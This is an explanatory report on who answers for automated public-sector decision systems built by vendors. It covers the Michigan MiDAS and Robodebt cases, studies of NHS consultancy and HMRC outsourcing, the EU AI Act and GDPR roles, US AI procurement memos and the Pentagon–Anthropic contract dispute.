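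The court found FAST's defence more persuasive because the company may have had little control over the policies. But FAST had agreed to make the letters comply with federal and state law, and Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. The court rejected the "just following orders" defence. A contractor who has reason to doubt an instruction can't escape liability just because the client gave it.

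FAST and CSG also objected that the Constitution mostly restrains governments, so private companies couldn't have violated anyone's right to due process. The district court answered in January 2022 that the companies had worked so closely with the agency that the law could treat them as part of the state. Its reasons included the shared workplace, the state email addresses and Tierney's supervision. It had earlier distinguished giving advice, which may not create liability, from managing a project on site, which can. Embedding therefore gave the vendors a weaker defence than a company delivering finished software from another city would have had. It also made it harder to establish who had written the questionnaire.

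These rulings decided whether a jury should hear the case. At that stage a judge reads disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so the statements about CSG and FAST are weaker than findings after a trial.

Three of the agency's managers left the case in March 2021 because no evidence showed that they had authorised or knowingly accepted the policies. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the appeals court granted the two remaining officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. By then the case was about four people whose benefits had already ended when MiDAS accused them. The state had sent them notices and allowed 30 days to appeal, and it took their money only months or years later. No earlier case clearly forbade this procedure, so the court didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional.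 The majority still called the program "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". The dissenting judge would have let a jury hear the case because the state had imposed the penalties before people had a fair chance to respond.

The four plaintiffs then settled with the vendors for a total of $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST's side said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company wasn't responsible for any of the harm.

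| Defendant | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Settled after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claim | $20 million, from the state |
| Three agency managers | Dismissed for lack of evidence | None |
| Moffett-Massey and Geskey | Excused by qualified immunity | None |
| FAST and CSG | Settled before trial | $180,000 |

The vendors' settlement was less than 1% of the state's, but it covered only four people. It came to $45,000 each before fees, several times what members of the *Bauserman* class received on average. The gap between the totals is therefore weak evidence of how a court would have divided the blame. It results more from the court's refusal to let the *Cahoo* plaintiffs represent everyone else.

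### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Michigan chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, Bridge Michigan reported. Deloitte had also built the system Tennessee uses to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Tennessee was already defending a class action over that system when Michigan chose Deloitte.

In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in August 2024 that Tennessee had broken Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. He found that the state's eligibility system sometimes failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong household and wrongly decided whether they qualified. He wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it.

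Some of these faults look more like errors in building the system than those in MiDAS. Michigan's software did much of what the agency had asked for, whereas no agency would want its software to put a child in a stranger's household. Yet Deloitte answered for less in court than FAST and CSG did, because the plaintiffs had sued the head of Tennessee's Medicaid programme, not the company. The judge therefore didn't need to decide whether a fault began in the state's instructions or in Deloitte's code. A state can try to recover money from its contractor under the contract, but that wouldn't give residents a public account of who made each mistake.

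### Robodebt had no need of an embedded vendor

Australia's Robodebt scheme used almost the same arithmetic as Michigan's, but government officials chose it themselves. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply old payslips, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that much every fortnight.

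Suppose someone earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost their job and claimed benefits until June. Averaging would spread that income over the whole year at A$500 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing. The agency would treat the A$500 in those fortnights as undeclared income and demand money back, although the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

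The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced the scheme to officials in the welfare departments. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income was inconsistent with the legislation. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

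A bad objective therefore doesn't require an embedded vendor. Michigan got its averaging rule from a consultant and Australia from its own officials, but both governments held income data for longer periods than those used to calculate benefits, and both wanted to recover overpayments. Convenient data also influenced the car-loan project and the hospital tool, regardless of who employed the builders. Embedding may still make a difference, because one case without vendor engineers can't show what they would have changed.

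Embedded engineers might have changed very little about Robodebt, because its officials had already been told in writing about the legal problem. In 2017 the government hired the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme. PwC prepared a critical draft report but never delivered it in final form. PwC wasn't embedded in the way that CSG was, yet its criticisms still didn't become a public warning. An embedded engineer who objects to a rule has the same difficulty, because the client who receives the objection is also paying the engineer's employer. Requiring such reviews to go to an auditor as well as the client would make them much harder to abandon.

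### From logic trees to learned models

All three systems largely followed rules that people had written. The district court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and FAST and CSG made the same point in their defence. The argument didn't help them, because the plaintiffs were complaining about unfair decisions, regardless of how the computer reached them. The appeals court likewise said it would have treated the officials the same way if staff had done all the work by hand.

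The same choices about objectives arise in newer systems. A team that builds a fraud model still has to decide how to handle missing information. Telling a language model to treat income as undeclared whenever the evidence is unclear would repeat MiDAS's mistake. An agency can still ask for full automation in its request for proposals, or give human reviewers the same faulty standard as the computer.

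Tracing an error to somebody's decision would be harder with machine learning. Anyone who read Michigan's logic tree could find the branch that treated a failure to reply as fraud, but a trained model has no such branch. Suppose the agency had used its MiDAS findings to train a model to recognise fraud. The state later overturned about 70% of the findings it reviewed, so most of the model's examples of fraud would have been accusations that the state couldn't defend. The model might have learned to associate moving house with fraud, because people who had moved missed the agency's letters. It could still have passed an acceptance test based on the same findings.

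Language models could fix one of MiDAS's defects. The questionnaire invited people to add a written statement, but the system ignored it unless they had also chosen "Other". A language model could extract details from the statement, such as someone having started work in March. But it could also treat two similar statements differently, leaving a claimant's lawyer with no fixed rule to challenge.

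The lawyers in *Cahoo* benefited from MiDAS's simple log, which put "batch" beside each step the computer took and an employee's name beside the others. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's cases, but the log showed "batch" at the deciding steps, which took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. To allow a similar check on a language model, an agency would need to keep the instructions, the model version, the documents the model read and its output for every case, in a form the agency could still open after the vendor had left.

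## Studies of consultants and outsourced IT: what happens to the client's own skills

An agency that keeps a full log of its system's decisions still needs someone who can read the log after the vendor leaves. Critics of outsourcing, including supporters of the consultocracy thesis, argue that clients who rely on outsiders gradually lose the staff who can do such work. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens with embedded AI engineers, but researchers and auditors have studied management consultants and outsourced IT for decades.

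### What hospitals got for £1.2 million a year

The most thorough statistical work is on the NHS. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, used the accounts of almost every acute hospital trust in England for the four financial years from 2009/10 to 2012/13. Mergers reduced the number of trusts from 128 to 120 over that period. The trusts spent nearly £600 million in total on management consultants, or about £1.2 million a year each. One trust spent £5.6 million in a single year, and only five didn't use consultants.

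NHS accounting rules define this spending as objective advice on an organisation's strategy, structure, management or operations. Trusts record outsourcing and auditing separately.

The researchers measured efficiency mainly with the Reference Cost Index, which compares what a trust spends on its mix of treatments with what the same mix costs on average across the NHS. A trust that scores 110 has costs 10% above average. As a second measure, they divided each trust's total spending by its number of beds. On both measures, a higher number means a less efficient trust.

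A simple comparison would be unfair because teaching hospitals, for example, treat more complicated cases and also hire more consultants. The researchers therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates how two things vary together while holding others constant. They allowed for teaching status, legal status, size, admissions per employee, empty beds, number of sites, local competition, local costs and each trust's efficiency in the previous year.

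| | Change in Reference Cost Index | Change in spending per bed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra £100,000 on consultants in the same year | +0.08 points | +£1,170 |
| Extra £100,000 on consultants in the previous year | +0.07 points | +£810 |

Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient on both measures, though the estimate for spending per bed in the second row is fairly uncertain. Kirkpatrick and colleagues calculate that each £100,000 spent on consulting was associated with about £880 of extra costs. At that rate, the average trust would have lost £10,600 a year on top of the fees.

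These two widely quoted figures appear to be a thousand times too small. The paper's tables give spending per bed in thousands of pounds, and an extra £1,170 for each of the average trust's 751 beds comes to about £880,000. The yearly loss would then be about £10.6 million. The other measure also implies a loss in the millions, since £1.2 million of consulting was associated with a rise of about one point in the index, and 1% of an average trust's spending was roughly £3 million. Sturdy calls the losses "quite small" in the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*, but the 3.5% to 8% fall in efficiency given on the same page would also amount to millions of pounds.

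The larger figure makes it harder to believe that consultants caused the whole difference, because £100,000 of bad advice would not normally add nearly £900,000 to a hospital's costs in the same year. Part of the increase is presumably the consultants' fees. Much of the rest could come from something that raises both costs and the demand for advice, such as a merger or a new building.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' model accounts for 91% of the variation in the index, but this is weak support for their argument that they probably haven't missed an important cause. The model includes last year's efficiency, which is a good predictor of this year's, so it can fit well and still leave out the reason a trust's costs rose.

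The average also includes some successes. *The inefficiency of using management consultants in public sector organisations*, a shorter article by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi, reports that among the quarter of trusts that spent the most, a third became modestly more efficient.

### The consultants' reply

The Management Consultancies Association, which represents British consulting firms, has claimed that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend. Its chief executive in 2018, Alan Leaman, objected that the least efficient trusts use consultants most because they need the most help, according to *Higher consulting spending makes NHS trusts less efficient, study suggests* (2018). Tamzen Isacsson, a later chief executive, repeated the point in a reply printed with Sturdy and Kirkpatrick's article *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good*, from CMA Australia.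 Isacsson added that the researchers hadn't focused on improvements in quality or interviewed any clients.

The researchers anticipated the objection about struggling trusts. They allowed for past efficiency and also checked whether one year's consulting predicted the next year's inefficiency, which it did. They then ran the analysis in reverse and found that inefficiency did not reliably predict spending on consultants, though they didn't publish those results. This is a good answer to Leaman's version of the objection, but managers may also hire consultants because they expect problems. A trust that plans to merge two hospitals next year may hire consultants now, before its costs rise, and these tests would make it look as if the consultants had caused the increase.

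Isacsson is only partly right about quality. The researchers compared trusts' spending on consulting with their scores in the national survey of hospital inpatients and found no significant relationship. But the survey covers things like cleanliness and how well staff explained the treatment, so it can't show whether more patients recovered. Interviews with clients would have helped to explain the results, although clients aren't neutral judges of consultants they chose.

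Haigh (2018), writing from the perspective of a firm that analyses the consulting industry, raises two further problems in *Are management consultants really making the NHS worse?* The first is that trusts may record temporary staff as consultants. The accounting definition should exclude people who only fill a vacancy, but trusts may not apply it strictly, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues themselves call total spending a crude measure. The second is that some projects take years to produce benefits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested only one year ahead, so they would miss the benefits of a slow project.

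The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that consultants usually save hospitals money within a year or so. It is much weaker evidence that they cause waste, and it doesn't measure anyone's skills.

### A habit or a continuing need?

Sturdy and colleagues next examined why trusts kept hiring consultants. They found that trusts that had used consultants heavily tended to use them even more later, though efficiency hadn't improved, and called this demand inflation. They again used four years of data from 120 trusts, according to *Research finds NHS use of management consultants is a harmful habit* (2021), a University of Bristol press release. They also found that outsourcing and the private financing of hospital buildings had worse results for efficiency when trusts took consultants' advice on them.

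Repeated spending doesn't prove that one contract caused the next. Suppose two trusts each spend £2 million a year on consultants for four years. In the first, the consultants use each project to sell another. The second is halfway through an eight-year rebuilding programme that always needed £2 million of advice a year. Past spending predicts later spending equally well in both, but only in the first did one contract lead to the next. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to find trusts that hired consultants for a reason unrelated to their needs, and check whether those trusts kept hiring consultants afterwards.

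From 2015, the most financially troubled NHS trusts needed a regulator's approval for any consultancy contract above £50,000. By early 2018 the regulator reported that trusts were spending £263 million a year on consultants, £150 million less than in 2013. If trusts could manage without the extra advice, much of the earlier demand was probably unnecessary, though some trusts may have gone without help they needed. Consultants also got other work in the NHS. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found them involved in three-quarters of the areas drawing up new regional plans.

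Sturdy thinks clients may be drawn to consultants by their high status, their close relationships with clients and the convenience of instant help from people who rarely challenge whoever is paying them. An embedded engineer can offer the same convenience, and vendors openly want their engineers to sell more to the client. Sturdy and Kirkpatrick recommend that consulting firms give repeat business less weight when deciding whom to promote. AI vendors could do the same when promoting their engineers.

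### More managers, more consultants

In their 2023 paper *Beyond hollowing out*, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that hospital trusts with more managers used external consultants more. The University of Bristol reports that the link was weaker in trusts with more internal consultants. The finding is evidence against a common worry about outsourcing, that a "hollowed-out" state cuts its staff, loses their skills and then pays outsiders to fill the gaps. If that were the main reason hospitals hired consultants, trusts with few managers should have hired the most.

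On the whole, the trusts that hired the most consultants had plenty of managers, which is a serious problem for the simple version of the theory. Managers may even create the demand for consultants, since they start projects, write business cases and know which firms to call. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency with a large programme office might bring in more vendor engineers than one with hardly any managers.

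A narrower version of the theory could still be true, because the number of managers doesn't show what they can do. An agency might employ 50 people who can commission a fraud score but nobody who can build one. The result for internal consultants fits this version, since internal consultants could do some of the work that a trust would otherwise buy. But trusts that dislike outside advice may also be more likely to set up internal teams. The finding also doesn't show that the other trusts once had such people and lost them.

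The NHS sometimes has the skills it needs but can't find them. University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* describes the first national study of internal consultancy teams in the English NHS, which the Bristol researchers completed in 2026. They found teams working on strategy, data analysis and the redesign of clinical services, and many people in the NHS didn't know these teams existed. A trust might therefore pay a firm for expertise that a neighbouring trust already has. The researchers are supporting a new network for these teams, so they aren't neutral about its prospects, and their evidence that internal consultants get better results is still preliminary.

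### Powerful suppliers and weak customers

Outsourced IT is closer to embedded engineering than consulting is, because the supplier leaves behind a system that has to keep running. *Digital Era Governance*, a 2006 book by Dunleavy and colleagues, compared the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan. According to an earlier conference paper, *Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry* (2004), they judged the industry's power partly by the kinds of contracts governments signed and by how far the largest firms dominated the market and its technology. Government systems performed worse as large suppliers took on more of their design and construction, according to a review of the book in Government Technology.

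In *The political economy of digital government* (2024), Margetts and Dunleavy, two of the book's researchers, describe how British and Australian departments wrote contracts so large that only the biggest suppliers could bid. American contracts were also huge, but US law preserved more competition. European governments kept their contracts small. Some agencies lost so much expertise that they were no longer "intelligent customers", able to judge what they were buying.

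Seven countries are too few to show that powerful suppliers caused the poor results. A government whose leaders don't care about technology will probably hand it to a supplier and also get bad systems. Margetts and Dunleavy found evidence of such indifference in Britain and Australia, where senior officials told them as late as 2005–2007 that online services should be basic. In 2009 only 0.5% of the British benefits department's dealings with the public were online, although more than half of the people it served had broadband.

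Governments have also rebuilt technical skills. Britain's Government Digital Service, a central team that grew to 800 people, helped departments redesign services and bring work in-house. The ten largest suppliers' share of the market fell from 53% in 2013 to 39% in 2015. The government then shrank the team, after the Treasury and the big departments noticed its growing budget. The US Digital Service placed its staff in separate departments, which seems to have helped it survive the change of president in 2017.

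Sometimes a new kind of supplier makes clients more capable. When a department rents cloud storage and processing from a company such as Amazon, its own staff have to work out which services it needs. Departments therefore had to improve their skills, and the cloud companies ran training for them. As with Anthropic's academy, staff who learned one company's tools may have become more reluctant to switch suppliers. In December 2023 Amazon's cloud business began three contracts with British departments worth nearly £894 million in total.

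### Which skills a client should keep

A client doesn't have to be able to build everything it buys. *Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology* (David Feeny and Leslie Willcocks, 1998) lists nine capabilities that a company should keep when it outsources IT. Several involve dealing with suppliers, such as buying wisely and monitoring contracts. Others are technical, including planning how systems fit together and "making technology work", which involves solving problems that every supplier blames on someone else. At the benefits agency, making technology work might mean employing someone who can find out whether a wrong accusation came from the tax records, the name-matching step or the model.

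Such staff also make the client's formal rights more useful. *Public Contracting for Private Innovation*, a 2019 paper by Joshua Bruce, John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman, compared ordinary American government research grants with cooperative agreements, which let officials monitor a project closely and influence its direction. Agencies were more likely to choose cooperative agreements when government scientists nearby had the relevant expertise. These agreements also led to more patents, even after the researchers accounted for how agencies chose between the two.

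That result supports giving well-informed officials a say during the work as well as when they sign the contract. It doesn't show that an agency without experts would benefit from the same powers. The study measured success by patents, which are a poor guide to whether a benefits system treats people fairly, so the link it found between expertise and control is more useful here than its measure of success.

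### How Britain's tax authority lost control of its IT

There is an unusually long record of how HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, became dependent on its IT suppliers and then tried to recover. Its predecessor signed the Aspire contract with the IT company Capgemini in 2004. Fujitsu and Accenture became the main subcontractors, and the contract came to cover 84% of HMRC's spending on technology. The National Audit Office concluded in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) that HMRC had relied too heavily on these suppliers' technical skills between 2004 and 2012.

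Aspire replaced an earlier outsourcing contract, so HMRC had probably lost some of its skills before Capgemini arrived. The auditors didn't measure what staff could do before either contract.

The suppliers did much of their job well. HMRC collected around £500 billion in tax a year with few serious failures. The average employee lost about 46 hours of work to IT problems in 2007–08 and six and a half in 2013–14. A client can therefore become dependent while the IT service it receives improves, which makes the dependence easy to ignore.

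HMRC's bargaining position suffered more. When it was short of money between 2007 and 2009, it secured savings by giving up important rights, including a share of unexpectedly high profits and the right to put services out to competition. It also agreed with Capgemini to change the scope, schedule or budget of more than 80% of projects after both sides had settled those terms. Some flexibility is sensible, but the auditors thought so many changes made it very hard to hold the suppliers to account.

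By 2014 the auditors expected the contract to cost £10.4 billion by its end in 2017, compared with the £4.1 billion that officials had used to evaluate Capgemini's bid.

| Reason for the increase | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| More modernisation and a wider range of services | £3.0 billion |
| Three-year extension | £2.3 billion |
| Combining the IT of two tax departments | £1.0 billion |

At least some of this growth met a real need, because the government had merged the two departments, even though it looks like demand inflation. The lack of competition is more worrying. HMRC never tested the market for any major part of the contract after 2004, even though comparisons with other buyers showed it had paid above market rates. It used those comparisons to negotiate savings, which it estimated at £750 million.

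HMRC began to rebuild its own skills in 2012, when it took back responsibility for how its systems fitted together. According to the National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016), HMRC started to manage Fujitsu and Accenture directly in January 2015, partly to understand their work better. That December, 228 of the suppliers' staff and contractors moved to a new government-owned company to help run three services. HMRC had also filled 18 of 20 senior IT posts, but it still found a 25% gap in its workforce's skills.

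HMRC had little leverage when it tried to leave the contract. In December 2014 Capgemini provisionally agreed to hand over everything by June 2017. Two months later, the benefits department announced that it would extend a contract with a different supplier. Capgemini took this as a sign that the government had relaxed its policy against extensions, and demanded extensions for some of its own services in return for releasing others early. HMRC left five services with Capgemini and Fujitsu until 2020. Margetts and Dunleavy report that the contract lasted 18 years, which would mean until 2022.

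Officials had reasons to be cautious. According to UK Parliament, HMRC couldn't tell MPs even roughly what it would cost to move staff, equipment and offices, and the Cabinet Office preferred an extension to a failure in tax collection. HMRC later budgeted £700 million for the replacement programme and expected it to save about £200 million a year, which would recover the cost in three and a half years. A small agency could not raise that much, however large the eventual savings.

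The transfer of the 228 people is probably the easiest part to copy. They already knew how the services worked, so HMRC could recover some knowledge by employing them. An agency with embedded engineers could negotiate for the right to hire some of them when the contract ends, although it might struggle to match an AI vendor's pay.

### AI contractors and cuts to government staff

American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Most entries don't list the system's developer. Among those that do, contractors had helped with 72% of the systems in full use but about half of those still in development.

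Brookings offers two explanations. Agencies may have become more capable and now do more of their newer projects themselves, or they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to turn it into a working service. The second explanation would mean that agencies lack the skills for the stage where embedded engineers do most of their work. Following the same projects for several years would show which explanation is right, but some agencies don't give their projects a consistent identifier.

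In 2024, during a hiring drive, federal agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its report in April 2026, they advertised 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. The government cut its workforce in early 2025, and recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss because many were still on probation. Staff left the US Digital Service, and the government cut 18F, another in-house digital team. Nobody has established how many AI specialists the government lost.

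Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) report in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that thousands of technologists had left the federal government by July 2026. Barbaccia was the federal chief information officer, and his return to Palantir is an example of the "revolving door" that Sturdy mentions as a possible reason for repeat contracts. It gives the vendor someone who knows how the government buys technology, though it doesn't show that he favoured Palantir while in office.

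The federal government chose to dismiss these staff, so their departure isn't evidence that vendors erode skills. If contractors now take on a larger share of the work, someone who looks only at the contracts might conclude that outsourcing weakened the agencies, when much of the weakness came first. Researchers therefore need records of when staff left and when contractors arrived. The agencies are already struggling to supervise the AI systems they have. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks.

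### Skills lost and skills never held

An agency can't lose a skill it never had. The distinction affects both who is to blame and what would help.

| Client | What happened to its skills | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC | Depended on suppliers, then partly rebuilt | Long outsourcing contracts |
| British central government | Built a digital team, then shrank it | Decisions about budgets and priorities |
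| American federal agencies | Recruited AI specialists, then lost some | Workforce cuts |
| Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied | Couldn't develop their own AI | Possibly never had the staff |

Most public agencies that buy AI probably resemble the cities more than HMRC. What they learn from a vendor should be compared with what they would have learned by hiring their own staff or buying a finished product. An agency that has never trained a model might learn a lot from an embedded engineer and still depend on the vendor afterwards. Its skills would not have eroded, even if it could have learned more.

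The same agency could also lose other skills. Its database staff know which records are unreliable, and its caseworkers know how to investigate a claim without a fraud score. If the vendor's pipeline takes over identifying unreliable records and the fraud model takes over much of the investigative work, the agency may stop training people to do either.

The hospital results apply only loosely to embedded engineers. A consultant usually leaves a report, which a trust can shelve at no further expense, whereas an engineer leaves a system that assesses claims every day and may stop working when the tax authority changes its data format. The agency then has to pay someone to fix it, even if the engineer did excellent work and nobody has formed a habit of buying outside help. A study of repeat spending would count this maintenance as demand inflation and so tend to exaggerate the problem.

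Client staff can also learn more from a running system than from a report, because they can change something and see what happens. They need access to the code and time to experiment, and a contract can provide both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues make a similar point, citing research in the NHS which suggests that consultants' value depends heavily on whether clients take part in the work and learn from it.

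Spending records alone can't show whether this happens. A direct test would be to have the benefits agency's own staff make a specific change without the vendor's help, such as retraining the fraud score on convictions. They could attempt comparable tasks before the engineers arrive, when the engineers leave, and a year later. If staff do better on the second attempt and worse on the third, they learned something and then forgot it. If they fail all three, the agency never had the skill and the engineers didn't pass it on. The agency has lost capability only if its staff do worse on the third attempt than on the first, and even then it should check whether its best analysts resigned for some other reason.

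## What laws and procurement rules say about who answers

An agency whose staff can't retrain its fraud score still has to answer for it when a claimant complains. Laws and purchasing rules are good evidence of where legislators and officials want responsibility to lie, but poor evidence of who chose the score's target or whether anyone complies. To compare the rules, suppose a vendor's engineer works on a benefits agency's computers and writes the system's instructions, acceptance test and threshold. The agency then runs the result as its "Fraud Risk Score".

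### Provider or deployer?

The EU AI Act places most duties on a system's "provider" or its "deployer". A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as the agency does. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name or trademark.

An agency that has a vendor's engineer build a system and then runs it under the agency's name is probably the provider as well as the deployer, even if none of its staff wrote the code. If the vendor supplied the same software under its own brand, the vendor would be the provider. Embedded work often produces a system that carries the client's name, so it can move most of the legal burden from vendor to client without either intending it.

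That burden is heavy for a benefits agency. The Act's "high-risk" category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system whose scores lead the agency to demand money back would very probably count.

| Role | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks, check the data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and confirm that the system complies before it goes into use |
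| Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to trained people with authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Deployer that is a public body | Also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use |

The "intended purpose" of a system is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general chatbot to assess benefit claims would change its purpose. When an embedded engineer is involved, it may be hard to say who made the change, because the vendor's employee wrote the chatbot's instructions and the agency put the result into use. The vendor and the agency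 should agree on their roles before the work starts, although a contract can't override the rules on modifications and changes of purpose.

These rules give a client with the skill to change a bad target a legal reason to leave it alone. If the vendor is the provider and the agency's own staff retrain the score on convictions, the agency will probably have modified it substantially and taken over the provider's duties. Moving the threshold within a range the provider had already assessed probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

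The Act's documentation rules are unusually precise. The provider must record the key design choices and the reasons for them, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The provider must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure, so the engineer would have to write down that recovered overpayments are being used to measure fraud. Regulators can demand this documentation, but claimants have no general right to see it.

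None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The later dates below come from *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and from AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

| Date | What starts to apply |
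|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 (unchanged) | Several transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as a fraud score |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into products |

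The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may help an engineer check whether the fraud score treats ethnic groups differently, since the check requires data on ethnicity.

### Controllers and processors

Data-protection law already applies to the fraud score. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the agency is the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the vendor is the processor. NHS England and Palantir divide the roles the same way. The vendor needs documented instructions from the agency and must warn the agency if it believes an instruction breaks data-protection law.

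Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a processor can choose technical details such as which software to use, but the controller must decide the essentials, including whose data to use, which data and for how long. The controller also needs a detailed description of the service and must actively approve it. By that standard, the agency must choose the training records, and a slide about a "fraud risk score" doesn't give it enough detail to approve that choice. The threshold is harder to classify because it uses no new data, and so can pass for a technical detail, but it determines whom the agency investigates.

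If a vendor starts choosing its own purposes for processing data, for example by using claimants' files to improve a product for other agencies, it becomes a controller for that processing.

When a claimant seeks compensation, the processor is liable only if it broke a duty that applies to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. An engineer who gets the deputy director to approve overpayments as the system's target therefore protects the vendor, even if the deputy director didn't understand the choice. This gives vendors a good reason to get approval but much less reason to explain the choice.

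### What American agencies must put in a contract

American federal agencies control vendors mainly through contracts. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos about AI. The memo on using AI created a "high-impact" category for systems that could affect people's rights or safety, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. A fraud score would qualify if the agency relied mainly on it to make decisions about benefits.

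*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo by OMB's director, covers contracts for which agencies sought bids on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that they renewed after that date.

| Subject | Rule | Effect on the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Agency data | Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public data or outputs without the agency's explicit consent | The vendor can't train another client's model on claimants' files |
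| Lock-in | Contracts must include protections, such as rights to code and models produced under the contract, or knowledge transfer | The agency could obtain the pipeline and the grader |
| Testing | For independent tests, agencies must use data they have defined, which the vendor should not be able to see | The engineer can't tune the score to the test |
| New AI features | Agencies should consider requiring notice in advance | The vendor might still add a language model unannounced |

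The testing rule applies to an engineer who writes the acceptance test for their own system. But an embedded engineer may have access to all the agency's data, so the agency would have to store its test cases somewhere the engineer can't reach. Vought also lets vendors run tests themselves, as long as the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough to verify.

Vought encourages agencies to state the outcome they want instead of specifying the work in detail. This fits Palantir's complaint that clients write bad specifications, but an agency that asks a vendor only to "reduce fraud" has not defined the target variable. Vought partly addresses this by telling agencies that pay for performance to consider whether their measures match the mission. Each purchase also needs a team from across the agency, but no particular person has to approve the target or the threshold. The suggested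 team members include experts in law, privacy and civil rights, but not caseworkers.

Compliance with the rules for high-impact systems has been poor so far, as Brookings found.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In October, the Pentagon's contracting office issued guidance supporting President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Such requirements concern a model's general behaviour, so a language model could meet them and still write case summaries that lean towards accusation because of the engineer's grader.

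### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Vought's memo does not cover AI in national-security systems. Much more therefore depends on the contract, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly fought over what their contract could contain.

Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. That autumn it asked the company to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After the company refused a final demand on 26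 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The government mainly argues that a company should have no veto over lawful military operations, because voters can remove a president but not a software supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company", as quoted by Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone for permission in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects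 to the uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two limits partly on technical grounds, saying that Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, did not think it reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. That offer matters to the argument that suppliers may refuse some uses, because a refusal constrains a government much less if it can buy elsewhere.

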